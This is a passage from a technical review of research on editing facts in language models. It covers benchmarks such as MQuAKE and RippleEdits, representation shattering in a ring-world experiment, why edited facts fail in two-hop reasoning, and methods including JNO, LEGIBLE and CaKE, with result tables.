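With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model outputs 3.33 for 3 + 2. Raising p to 3 increases the output to 4.29. The output is exactly 5 only when S = 0.5, which means the representation doesn't encode pairs at all.

In another task, a context determines which of two features decides the answer. A sum can solve this if the model has seen each feature value in each context, because the sum can include a term for each of those pairs. But in the hardest version, the context alone predicts the answer in two thirds of the training examples. Some models learn this shortcut, which gives the wrong answer for every held-out combination. Whether a model learns the rule or the shortcut depends on details such as its depth, which may be one reason studies of disentanglement disagree.

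Trained image networks showed the same two problems. When they added the values of two pictures, their answers for new pairs were too small, and they did worse than chance on the hardest context task. Their outputs were also close to sums of the kind the theorem describes. However, the theorem doesn't limit networks that learn new internal features, and the repaired spot decoders solve a task that a sum cannot.

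### Separate processing and its consequences for editing

Concepts have separate representations if each has its own units or directions at some layer. They have separate processing if later layers treat each concept the same way whatever it occurs with. The original spot decoder has separate representations of x and y at its input, but it doesn't process them separately. In the decoder trained on stripes and spots, an x value tends to produce a vertical stripe whatever the y value is, and later layers find the intersection. Concepts that are processed separately can therefore still interact, but the network needs one rule for combining them that works for all combinations.

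An edit can therefore change only the intended concept at one layer and still produce the wrong output. In the small grid, changing the x input from 1 to 3 moves a spot from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The same change to a spot at (1, 3) should move it to (3, 3), but the decoder draws four faint spots instead. An engineer who tested the edit only on familiar combinations would conclude that it worked.

Montero and colleagues' image-editing task comes close to a direct test of this. The 2021 model receives two images and must redraw one with a single factor, such as shape, taken from the other. When the required result was a combination held out in the harder test, the error was 346, compared with 50 on training combinations, and the model often drew the wrong shape. The encoder may have caused some of these errors, though, so they don't show how well the edit would work if the encoder's code were correct.

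Two other studies tested interventions on data that differed from the training data, but neither used new combinations of familiar concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) corrected concept values inside image classifiers when the images were blurred, rotated or reduced in size. On heavily reduced images, the best method was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones, so an intervention's success can depend on how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* tests whether directions in language models can still measure and change a concept when a correlation from training weakens or reverses.

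It is therefore still an inference that a lasting edit to a model's weights may fail on new combinations even if it works on familiar ones. To test this, researchers would have to edit a concept at a layer where it is separate, then compare the results on familiar and held-out combinations. As with two-hop questions, the model would have to get the held-out combinations right before the edit.

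## What factual edits do to related knowledge and reasoning

Facts are the easiest way to test how an edit affects untrained combinations, because each edited fact is part of many reasoning chains whose correct answers researchers can work out. Two 2023 benchmarks showed that a model can recall edited facts almost perfectly and still fail most questions that depend on them.

### Chains that run through an edited fact

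In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, keeping only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They used ChatGPT to write three versions of a question about each chain, then replaced one or more of the facts with false ones and worked out the new answer. One question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The true answer is Emeryville, because the creator, Andrew Stanton, works for Pixar. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer becomes Beijing.

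They edited GPT-J separately for each chain and counted a question as correct if the model answered any of its three versions correctly. The editing methods included MEND, which trains a second network to turn an edit into a weight change, and MEMIT, which extends ROME to write many facts at once across several layers.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Chained questions correct | Correct when writing out the steps |
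|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After the MEMIT edits, GPT-J still had every fact it needed for 91.3% of the chains. If it had combined those facts as well as before, it would have answered about 37% of the questions, so missing facts explain little of the fall to 7%. But the unedited model had an easier task. It may have memorized some of its answers, because plenty of text mentions WALL-E and Pixar together, whereas no text connects WALL-E with Glasgow. GPT-J may already have been weak at new chains before the edits, which would explain part of the gap.

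Editing in true facts also lowers accuracy on related questions. A second set of 1,868 questions uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. ROME and MEMIT wrote in all of these facts, but accuracy on questions such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. MEND did much better when the model wrote out its steps, with accuracy falling from 46.8% to 38.2%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code a new answer instead of integrating the new fact with the rest of the model's knowledge.

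### Other consequences of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced a broader benchmark, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They use "ripple effect" to mean propagation, although two of their six tests check for spillover. Their running example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Correct result after the edit |
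|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Nicholas's sibling |
| Compositionality I | Nicholas's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | The new sibling also appears when the question uses Prince's full name, Prince Rogers Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
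| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The edits cover 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. Even so, average accuracy across the six tests was only 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the editing method and the set of facts. Models got at least 87% of the alias questions right in every setting. They did much worse on logical consequences when the subject was popular, about which a model has more to update. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 54% of the logical consequences right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

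The results are just as bad for facts that only had to stay the same. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored about 38% on both kinds of two-hop question and about 38% on relation specificity, which means the edited model lost most of what it had known about the subject's other relations, such as Prince's mother. With Llama 7B and popular subjects, ROME preserved 21% of these facts. When the new fact was put in the prompt and the weights were left unchanged, the model got 78% of them right. The model could therefore answer most of these questions, and changing the weights caused much of the loss.

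The failures also suggest that edits damage related knowledge rather than leaving it unchanged. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of Llama 7B after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. It gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%.

### Editing the consequences as well

More recently, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to control both problems together in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They call propagation a positive ripple effect and spillover a negative one. When they tested five existing editors on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the model's answers went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 67% and 71%.

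AlphaEdit did poorly here despite its good locality scores on CounterFact. CounterFact checks whether facts about other subjects stay unchanged, while the facts that should stay unchanged in this test are mostly about the edited subject. Facts about the same subject share a key at the subject's name, so protecting other keys doesn't preserve them. In one example, an edit moves the basketball player LeBron James from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. After a ROME edit, the model failed to update his team's city from Cleveland and wrongly claimed that the Lakers had drafted him.

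Huang and colleagues propose Joint Neighborhood Optimization, or JNO, which edits a fact together with its listed consequences. Changing the US president from Biden to Trump, for example, also changes the First Lady but not the capital or the currency. JNO chooses the new values for all the facts that should change before it touches the weights. If fact i has key kᵢ and new value vᵢ, it minimizes

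Σᵢ −log p(new answer i) + 1.2 Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)|vᵢ − Wkᵢ|² + 0.9 Σᵢ,ⱼ sᵢⱼ|vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The first sum makes each value produce its new answer. The second penalizes large changes, especially where dᵢ is high because the key is close to that of a fact that should stay. The third penalizes different values for facts with similar keys, and sᵢⱼ increases this penalty as the keys get closer. This penalty is needed because one matrix has to map both keys to their values. If the keys are 0.1 apart and their values are 2 apart, the matrix must stretch the difference 20-fold, which takes large weights.

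If the chosen values still don't produce the intended answers, JNO refuses the edit. Otherwise it writes them in with a version of AlphaEdit. On Llama 3 8B and 839 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits, it did better than nine other methods on everything except the edit itself:

| Test | AlphaEdit | Best competitor | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 99.2% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical consequences | 60.5% | 63.1% | 72.1% |
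| Two-hop questions | 43.2% | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Aliases | 62.6% | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Other facts about the subject | 55.7% | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Other valid answers to the edited question | 41.4% | 49.7% | 63.8% |

JNO refused 31 of the 839 edits, which lowered its score on the edited facts but protected other facts. Without refusals, its two-hop score was 52.5%, still slightly above the best competitor's.

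JNO derives related facts from logical rules and writes them in as extra edits, so these gains don't show that the edited model works out consequences for itself. The rules cover the same kinds of consequence that RippleEdits tests, although JNO doesn't use the benchmark's questions or answers. The other methods received the same extra facts, so JNO's lead comes from how it writes them. In a separate comparison with a MEMIT-style final step, editing only the requested fact gave a two-hop score of 39.1%. Adding the related facts without joint planning raised it to 43.9%, and joint planning raised it to 55.8%. Huang and colleagues don't claim that JNO handles consequences nobody listed, because two edited models can agree on every fact in a finite list and still differ on one outside it.

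Longer chains of reasoning remain difficult. On 200 MQuAKE questions, JNO made the new answer more likely than the old one for 46% of two-hop questions and 25% of four-hop ones. This is an easier standard than producing the right answer, so these scores can't be compared with the 7% above.

### A world of three rings

It is hard to tell which shared structure an edit disturbs in a real language model. Nishi and colleagues therefore built a small world of 2,048 entities and arranged all of them on each of three rings, in a different random order on each. Every ring has eight relations, which point to the entities one, two, three or four steps away in either direction. A fact might state that entity 7 is two steps clockwise from entity 1 on the first ring.

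They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world. Some steps combined two relations, such as "one step clockwise on the first ring, then two steps anticlockwise on the second". The training data left out some of these combinations. It also left out one direction of some facts, so the model might see that B follows A but never that A precedes B. Before any edits, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the trained facts, depending on the ring, and did about as well on the missing directions. It got 79% to 94% of the untrained combinations right. Its hidden states for the entities also formed rings, so it had learned a structure that many facts shared.

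To measure how far an edit disturbs this structure, Nishi and colleagues compare the distances between all pairs of entities in the model's hidden states:

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D contains the distances before the edit, D′ contains those after it, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. For example, three entities at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line have distances of 1, 1 and 2. If an edit moves the last entity to 3, the distances become 1, 2 and 3, and R is √2/√6, or 0.58. R doesn't by itself show that a shape has broken, because doubling every distance gives R = 1 and leaves the shape intact. But plots of the hidden states showed that the rings did break up after the more harmful edits. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering.

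They made two kinds of edit with ROME. A corrective edit fixes a fact the model had learned wrongly. A counterfactual edit replaces a correct answer with a false one, and its distance is the number of steps on the ring between the two answers. The losses below are in percentage points, each averaged over many single edits, and come from a ring that the edit didn't concern and that the method was set to preserve.

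| Edit | Loss of recall | Loss on untrained combinations | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 23 | 32 | – |
| Counterfactual, distance 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Counterfactual, distance 2 | 67 | 71 | 20.8 |
| Counterfactual, distance 3 | 75 | 79 | 25.3 |
| Counterfactual, distance 4 | 75 | 79 | 27.3 |

Introducing one false fact at distance 2 or more destroyed most of the model's knowledge, including facts on unrelated rings. Even correcting a mistake seriously reduced accuracy. Across models with different corrective edits, R explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

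The relationship is very close, but it doesn't prove that broken rings cause the errors, since one large weight change could produce both. Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the edit distance comes close to an experiment on the geometry, but they don't claim a formal proof. A stronger test would restore the ring after an edit and check whether accuracy returned.

### The same pattern in larger models

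Nishi and colleagues also edited Llama 3 8B Instruct, which represents the months of the year as a ring. For example, September comes eight months after January, and they edited the model to answer August, July or June instead, which are one, two and three months from the correct answer. They used MEMIT to make 36 such edits for each distance, covering every month and three different intervals. As the distance grew, the ring became more distorted, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, gradually declined.

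Llama's gradual decline over 36 edits is much milder than the small model's collapse after one. Llama could also reason step by step on the benchmark, so its results are weak evidence about latent composition. In a test on GPT-2 XL, the researchers edited the model to place 25 European cities in other countries. Choosing the country farthest from the city's own in the model's representation caused only about 15% more distortion than choosing the closest. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar relationship over long runs of edits, where larger distortions generally went with worse recall of the edited facts, worse locality and less success in applying the new facts to related questions for several methods. The paper treats distortion as a warning sign because a distorted representation doesn't always lead to wrong answers.

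### Lost facts or lost composition

In the ring world, recall fell almost as far as accuracy on untrained combinations. Averaged over the three rings, the unedited model scored 97% on recall and 87% on combinations. If lost facts were the only cause and disappeared independently, the score on combinations would fall with the square of the share of recall that survives:

| Edit | Recall after the edit | Combinations expected from lost facts alone | Combinations measured |
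|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 75% | 51% | 55% |
| Counterfactual, distance 1 | 95% | 84% | 82% |
| Counterfactual, distance 2 | 30% | 9% | 16% |
| Counterfactual, distance 4 | 22% | 4% | 8% |

Only the smallest counterfactual edits harmed combinations more than this estimate predicts, by about two points. For the other edits, lost facts more than account for the harm. These numbers therefore give little reason to think that editing damages composition in particular.

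The published averages don't rule out a loss specific to composition either, and they are too coarse to calculate one. Suppose half of the edits destroy every fact and the other half do no damage. Recall then averages 50%, and so does the score on combinations, although the formula predicts 25%. A real loss of composition could lower the combination score from 50% to 25% and still match the formula. Some combinations may also need only one lookup, since one step clockwise followed by two more is the same as the relation "three steps clockwise".

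MQuAKE shows the opposite pattern, in which the model knows the facts but fails to chain them. But its chains include the edited fact, so it measures whether a model can use new knowledge, not whether it has lost an ability. In RippleEdits, a failed two-hop question could mean either that the model no longer knew the second fact or that it couldn't combine the two. Cohen and colleagues checked the supporting facts before the edit but not afterwards, and the relation specificity scores suggest that many facts don't survive.

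### Causes of the damage

The editing method clearly matters. Nishi and colleagues repeated the ring experiment with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, another successor to ROME. These are the losses in percentage points, again on a ring that should have stayed the same:

| Method | Combinations, corrective edit | Recall, distance 4 | Combinations, distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 32 | 75 | 79 |
| MEMIT | 8 | 59 | 64 |
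| AlphaEdit | 6 | 54 | 62 |
| PMET | 3 | 46 | 54 |

A better method than ROME avoids about nine tenths of the damage from corrective edits but only about a third of the damage from distant counterfactual edits. Most of ROME's damage when correcting mistakes was therefore avoidable. The counterfactual edits are a harder problem, because all four methods cause severe damage when making them.

A false fact may do harm partly because it contradicts the other relations on its ring, but that can't be the whole explanation. If someone changes which entity is one step clockwise from entity 1, the other seven relations on that ring still imply the old answer. Corrective edits, however, agree with the true ring and still did harm. The three rings are also independent, so a false fact on one contradicts nothing on the other two, yet the harm was almost equal on all three.

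The size of the weight change offers a better explanation. In ROME's formula, an edit's effect on other keys grows with the gap between the old and new values. A more distant answer probably needs a larger gap, so the edit has more effect on unrelated entities whose keys overlap with the edited one. This would also help explain why edits at distance 1 have such mild effects, since neighbouring entities have similar hidden states and a small change may be enough to turn one answer into the other.

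On this account, overlap determines how far the damage spreads. The small transformer's hidden states have only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so its directions must overlap heavily. Nishi and colleagues also attribute the fragility of edits to entangled, compressed storage. Huang and colleagues found supporting evidence in GPT-J, where edits spilled over to unrelated facts more often when those facts' keys were close to the edited key or tightly packed together. Both findings are indirect, and a clearer test would repeat the same edits on wider models trained on the same rings.

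The ring experiment is the best evidence so far that reuse can make editing harder. The model uses one ring to represent eight relations for every entity, which lets it infer facts and combinations it never saw, and the edits broke that ring. But a counterfactual edit makes one fact an exception to the ring. An edit that moved an entity and updated all its relations consistently might do less harm. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model that memorized the same facts without forming rings, so it can't show whether the shared structure made the damage worse or whether any network as densely packed with facts would have been damaged as much.

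Several newer methods try to protect shared structure during an edit. *ManiEdit* (2026) builds on the shattering results and treats an edit as a local shift that should not change the surrounding geometry. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) protects a small set of core directions and adjusts the protection to how editable each fact is, in runs of up to 10,000 edits. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) goes further by keeping edits out of the directions that carry meaning common to many facts. This should reduce spillover but could also hinder propagation, because a fact stored outside the shared directions may be harder for the rest of the model to use.

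## Why a model can state an edited fact but not reason with it

After the MQuAKE edits, GPT-J still had nearly all the facts it needed but rarely chained them. To see why, it helps to follow how a model answers a two-hop question when it can't write out the steps.

### How a model chains two facts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six open models with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". They dropped any prompt that a model could still answer with the song or the word "performer" removed, since it might have guessed or memorized the answer. They then used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a separate prompt that makes the model name what the state represents.

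They found a sequence of three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model forms the bridge entity, John Lennon, at the last token of "the performer of *Imagine*".
2. In the middle layers, the model passes information about Lennon on to the last token of the whole question.
3. In the later layers, it looks up the spouse at that last token.

In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first became detectable around layer 8 on average, and the answer around layer 17. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in only about half of the questions that the model answered correctly, so either the method sometimes misses it or the model sometimes computes the answer another way.

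Detecting the bridge doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using questions such as "What is the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" They replaced the bridge's representation at the last token, for example swapping France for China. The answer changed as expected in 85% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 97% for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked in about 55% of cases for both models.

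Each layer runs only once per token, so a bridge that appears late leaves few layers for the second lookup. Among the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Yao and colleagues detected the bridge at the last token in 68%, on average at layer 13 of 32. The model could state some second facts on their own but could not use them in any chain that led to them. Among the questions that needed those facts, Yao and colleagues detected the bridge in only 18%, on average at layer 21.

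Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so the models could process it through more layers. For up to 66% of the questions the models had answered incorrectly, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit, because they searched through the choices knowing which answer was right.

### Too late, or tied to one wording

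An edit in a late layer can give the correct answer to a direct question but take effect too late for the model to use the new fact in a chain of reasoning. Yao and colleagues traced an edit made with WISE, a method that changes late layers, and found that the new answer became prominent only at layer 29.

He and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J at four layers to measure the effect of depth. Their two-hop questions included 240 in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. For example, Lena's new citizenship is the first fact needed to answer "Who is the head of state of Lena's country?" If Lena has written a novel, her citizenship is the second fact needed to answer "Which country is the novel's author a citizen of?"

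Edits at later layers also generalize less well to other wordings, as the falling overlap between keys suggested. To separate the two effects, the table also reports two-hop accuracy divided by accuracy on a reworded question about the edited fact alone.

| Edited layer | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact first | Relative to the single question | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact second | Relative to the single question |
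|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 31% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 25% | 6.7% | 9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 20% | 8.9% | 17% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10% | 10.0% | 36% |

An edited fact works best in an early layer when it is used first in the reasoning, and in a late layer when it is used second. But an edit at layer 20 works for so few rewordings that the model still answers only 10% of the questions where a late layer is best.

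An engineer can't know in advance which position a fact will take, so He and colleagues tried writing the same fact into six layers (5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20). They measured locality separately, on 100 CounterFact edits.

| | Layer 5 only | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop accuracy, edited fact first | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Two-hop accuracy, edited fact second | 3.9% | 39.8% |
| Average of the two | 16.1% | 31.6% |
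| Locality | 76.3% | 17.0% |

Copying the fact roughly doubled average two-hop accuracy, but it destroyed most of the model's locality and made the model's generated text very repetitive. This measured trade-off between recombination and clean editing comes from making copies, so it doesn't show that sharing one representation would cause the same trade-off.

Even the benefit may be smaller than it looks. All of the gain came from questions in which the edited fact is second, where the right answer is the word that the edit trains the model to produce. A model that gave this word in reply to almost any related question would do well on them. The low locality score suggests that the edited model does this, as do the results on questions in which the edited fact comes first, where that word is the bridge entity. He and colleagues counted the cases in which the right answer would have ranked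 first if the bridge entity were excluded. The unedited model named the bridge instead in 3% of these cases, compared with 30% after an edit at layer 5 and 56% after six copies.

### Producing a word or representing an entity

Storing a fact in the right layer isn't always enough for a model to reason with it. Balesni and colleagues, who originally called the failure to chain separately learned facts the "two-hop curse", suggested another cause. Training on "Lena is a citizen of Japan" teaches a model to form a hidden state that makes it output "Japan". To answer a question about Lena's country, the model needs a hidden state from which it can retrieve facts about Japan, and the two states may differ.

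Two additional training objectives didn't help. One pushed the bridge's hidden state towards predicting the right word, and the other pushed it towards the word's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives much stronger evidence for this explanation. It first separates questions whose answer is the newly written word from questions where that word is only a bridge to the answer. In the standard test set for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of 300 two-hop cases are of the first kind, and the model already answers more than 80% of these correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. The question about Lena's head of state is of the second kind, of which Shi collected 213.

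The main experiment replaces the bridge's hidden state. In Lena's case it would work like this:

1. Run the unedited model on "This is about Japan" and record its hidden state at "Japan".
2. Edit the model, then ask it for the head of state of Lena's country.
3. At one of the layers where the second lookup uses the bridge, replace the hidden state at the end of the phrase for Lena's country with the recorded one.

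On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21–28% depending on the editing method. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The edited models could still do the second lookup when they had a usable bridge entity. In models that chained edited facts well, putting the old entity back cut accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%.

Fine-tuning barely changed the bridge. At layer 24 of 28, its relative squared distance from the new entity was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after. In many of their errors, the fine-tuned models answered with the bridge itself, such as "England" when asked for a head of state.

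### Training the bridge directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM trains the model to state the new fact. The second term is

L_read = |h − e|² / |e|²

Here h is the edited model's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena", and e is the unedited model's hidden state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Both come from the layer where the second lookup finishes using the bridge. Shi identified it by blocking later tokens from attending to the bridge and finding the layer at which this stopped doing much harm. L_keep has the same form but covers three other people, and it penalizes any change in the hidden states for their countries. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

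Shi compares LEGIBLE with CaKE, the editing method that Yao and colleagues built on their analysis. CaKE trains a model on practice tasks that use the new fact, with temporary labels such as "Japan is colored green" followed by a question about the green country. In their own tests on Llama 3 8B, CaKE answered 57% of multi-hop MQuAKE questions and AlphaEdit 10%. Shi's results for Qwen2.5-7B look quite different because the first column counts only the 213 questions that depend on a new bridge:

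| Method | Correct with a new bridge | Neighbouring facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own facts, no edit | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 98% | 99% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The neighbouring facts concern the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. CaKE does no better than fine-tuning on questions about these facts. Shi attributes CaKE's advantage elsewhere to questions whose answers already appear in CaKE's training text.

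LEGIBLE even did better than the unedited model did with its own facts. The answer format could explain part of this, since trained models answer briefly and untrained ones often start reasoning aloud. But Shi also used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts the model already knew, with examples that made every model answer directly. Accuracy on chains whose second fact was not in the training rose from 75% to 89%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. This suggests that models store many of their own facts in a form that is hard to chain.

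The choice of target in L_read matters more than adding an extra term. Shi changed only the target, e, and measured accuracy across three models. Accuracy was 22% to 23% with the direction that makes the model output the word, 25% to 27% with the input embedding, and 62% to 71% with LEGIBLE's target. This would explain why the objectives that Balesni and colleagues tried failed. On Balesni and colleagues' benchmark, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity.

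These results are evidence against a general conflict between editing and recombination. LEGIBLE moves the phrase for Lena's country towards the representation of Japan that the model already uses, rather than creating a separate copy for Lena, and this improves both chaining and locality compared with fine-tuning. Protecting neighbours also seems to do little harm to recombination. When Shi raised the number of protected subjects from three to 30, the share of neighbouring facts kept rose from 64% to 80%, and accuracy on questions with a new bridge went from 56% to 59%, although there were only 27 such questions.

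LEGIBLE's edits are better than fine-tuning, but they still lose a third of neighbouring facts on Qwen2.5-7B and more than half on Llama 3 8B.

### Subjects that the question doesn't name

AlphaEdit comes closest to a clean edit in Shi's comparison. It kept nearly all neighbouring facts, and its accuracy with a new bridge was within about five percentage points of the model's own on all three models. An edit can therefore be very local without chaining worse than ordinary knowledge when the question names the edited subject.

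The picture changes when the edited fact comes second. These are the ranges across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B:

| Edited fact | AlphaEdit | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 30–58% | 61–80% |
| Second only | 6–12% | 73–94% |
| Both | 2–10% | 85–89% |

AlphaEdit changes what the early layers retrieve when they process the subject's name. The question "Which country is the novel's author a citizen of?" doesn't name Lena, so the model has to identify her as the author first, and the edit mostly fails to take effect. ROME's 3.9% at layer 5 fits the same explanation.

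AlphaEdit's narrow trigger probably also helps explain its high locality. An edit that responds only to one name leaves other subjects alone, but it also misses questions that lead to the edited subject without using that name. Tests of neighbouring facts detect only the first effect, and they don't cover other facts about the edited subject, which AlphaEdit often damaged in the JNO experiments.

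LEGIBLE's high scores in the last two rows also need some caution, because the answer there is the newly written word, and some correct answers could come from giving that word even where it doesn't belong. Fine-tuning also does well on such questions, yet it loses most neighbouring facts.

### Other explanations for the same failure

Three other papers from 2026 explain the failure differently. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning leaves facts in layers that the model doesn't use when it chains facts together. They taught models facts from biomedical and academic databases, so both facts in a chain were new. Qwen2.5-7B recalled over 99% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12% of the chained questions about them.

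Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state of the question's starting entity from one layer to another, without adding any information. Accuracy rose to 50% with the best choice of layers. Copying a state from an unrelated fact gave 19%. Copying worked best from early or late layers into middle ones. They suggest that training stops spreading a fact through the layers once the model can recall it, because the loss is then close to zero.

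Their remedy, LRSD, trains the middle-layer state of the starting entity to resemble its late-layer state. It nearly doubled chaining accuracy on two small Qwen models and raised it by about 20% on two Llama models. In Shi's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, however, LRSD scored 23% with a new bridge, below fine-tuning's 30%, and kept only 16% of neighbouring facts. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Shi's chains lead from a new fact to an entity the model already knows well.

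Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the second lookup. When their small transformer handles a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into output. In a chain, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, which they never learned to do for facts that appeared only on their own in training. As evidence, they found that an almost linear transformation maps the layer 5 state to the final state for single facts but not for chains.

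A looped architecture, which runs the same four layers twice, fixed this. Because the same weights do both lookups, the bridge has to be in a form those weights can take as input. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on chains whose second fact had never appeared in a training chain, and to 84% on chains where neither fact had. On natural-language data, the same design reached 79% and 66%, respectively.

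Looping lets a model use one stored fact in either position, unlike writing the fact into six layers, so a single edit could in principle update both uses. This remains a prediction because Zhang and colleagues didn't edit their looped models, but doing so would be one of the most direct tests of whether reuse makes editing easier.

Both accounts could be right, since theirs fits cases where the second fact is new and Shi's fits cases where the first fact is new. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) disagree more fundamentally. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, they argue that models fail because they have not been trained to reason with the new fact.

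One method puts each new fact into a short background story and has the model write multi-hop questions that depend on that fact. One copy of the model answers with the story in its prompt, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the story. On Qwen3-32B, this raised accuracy on multi-hop MQuAKE questions to 89%, compared with 36% for the same kind of training on single-fact questions. It also preserved more neighbouring facts, 83% compared with 61%.

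Practice clearly helps, but the result doesn't show why. The practice questions chain the new fact with old ones, so the model may have rehearsed some of the chains in the test. Gao and colleagues also tested reworded questions, which rules out memorized phrasing but not rehearsed chains. Shi tried a reduced version with about five practice questions per edit on smaller models and got only 34% to 38% with a new bridge, but that version differs from the original in too many ways to refute the original result.

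### When the model writes out its steps

Written reasoning ought to avoid most of these problems because it puts the bridge into the text, so the second lookup can start from the first layer.

Gao and colleagues found that this often fails with older editing methods. After AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-32B recalled 97.6% of the false facts from MQuAKE when it answered directly, but only 35.5% when it reasoned first. Its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 17.6% to 14.2%.

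Gao and colleagues saw a similar drop with their own method. When they trained the model only on final answers, its multi-hop accuracy fell from 89% to 44% once it wrote out its reasoning. In one case it correctly stated the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then called this fictional and reverted to the original fact. They attribute this to the implausibility of such edits. Training on full reasoning traces raised accuracy to 83%.

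Implausibility can't fully explain AlphaEdit's drop in recall, though, because recall fell even further on realistic updates, such as new officials and company heads, from 96.5% to 17.5%. A more likely reason is that the old fact survives elsewhere in the weights, and a longer answer gives it more chances to resurface. With Gao and colleagues' method, written reasoning helped on these updates. It raised accuracy from 72% to 99% on questions that combine two or three new facts, even though the training used only final answers.

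Smaller models gain less from writing out their steps. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, prompting Qwen2.5-7B to do so raised its accuracy on chains of new facts from 12% to 39%, but lowered it from 77% to 40% on questions about which entity two facts have in common.

Models reason much better with a new fact when it is in the prompt. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-J the new fact along with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and it answered 82% of MQuAKE questions, compared with 18% after ROME edits. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason over new facts that a search system retrieves for each question. Both methods leave the old fact in the weights, so they show that models can reason with new information, but not that this information can be edited into the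 weights.

LEGIBLE's results come only from direct answers, so it is unclear whether its edits would still work when a model writes out its reasoning. The results also come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and mostly from one edit at a time. Accuracy on the chains with untouched second facts rose from 75% to 89% when Shi rewrote 213 known facts one by one, but only to 81% when Shi rewrote them jointly.

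## What it costs to train separation into a network

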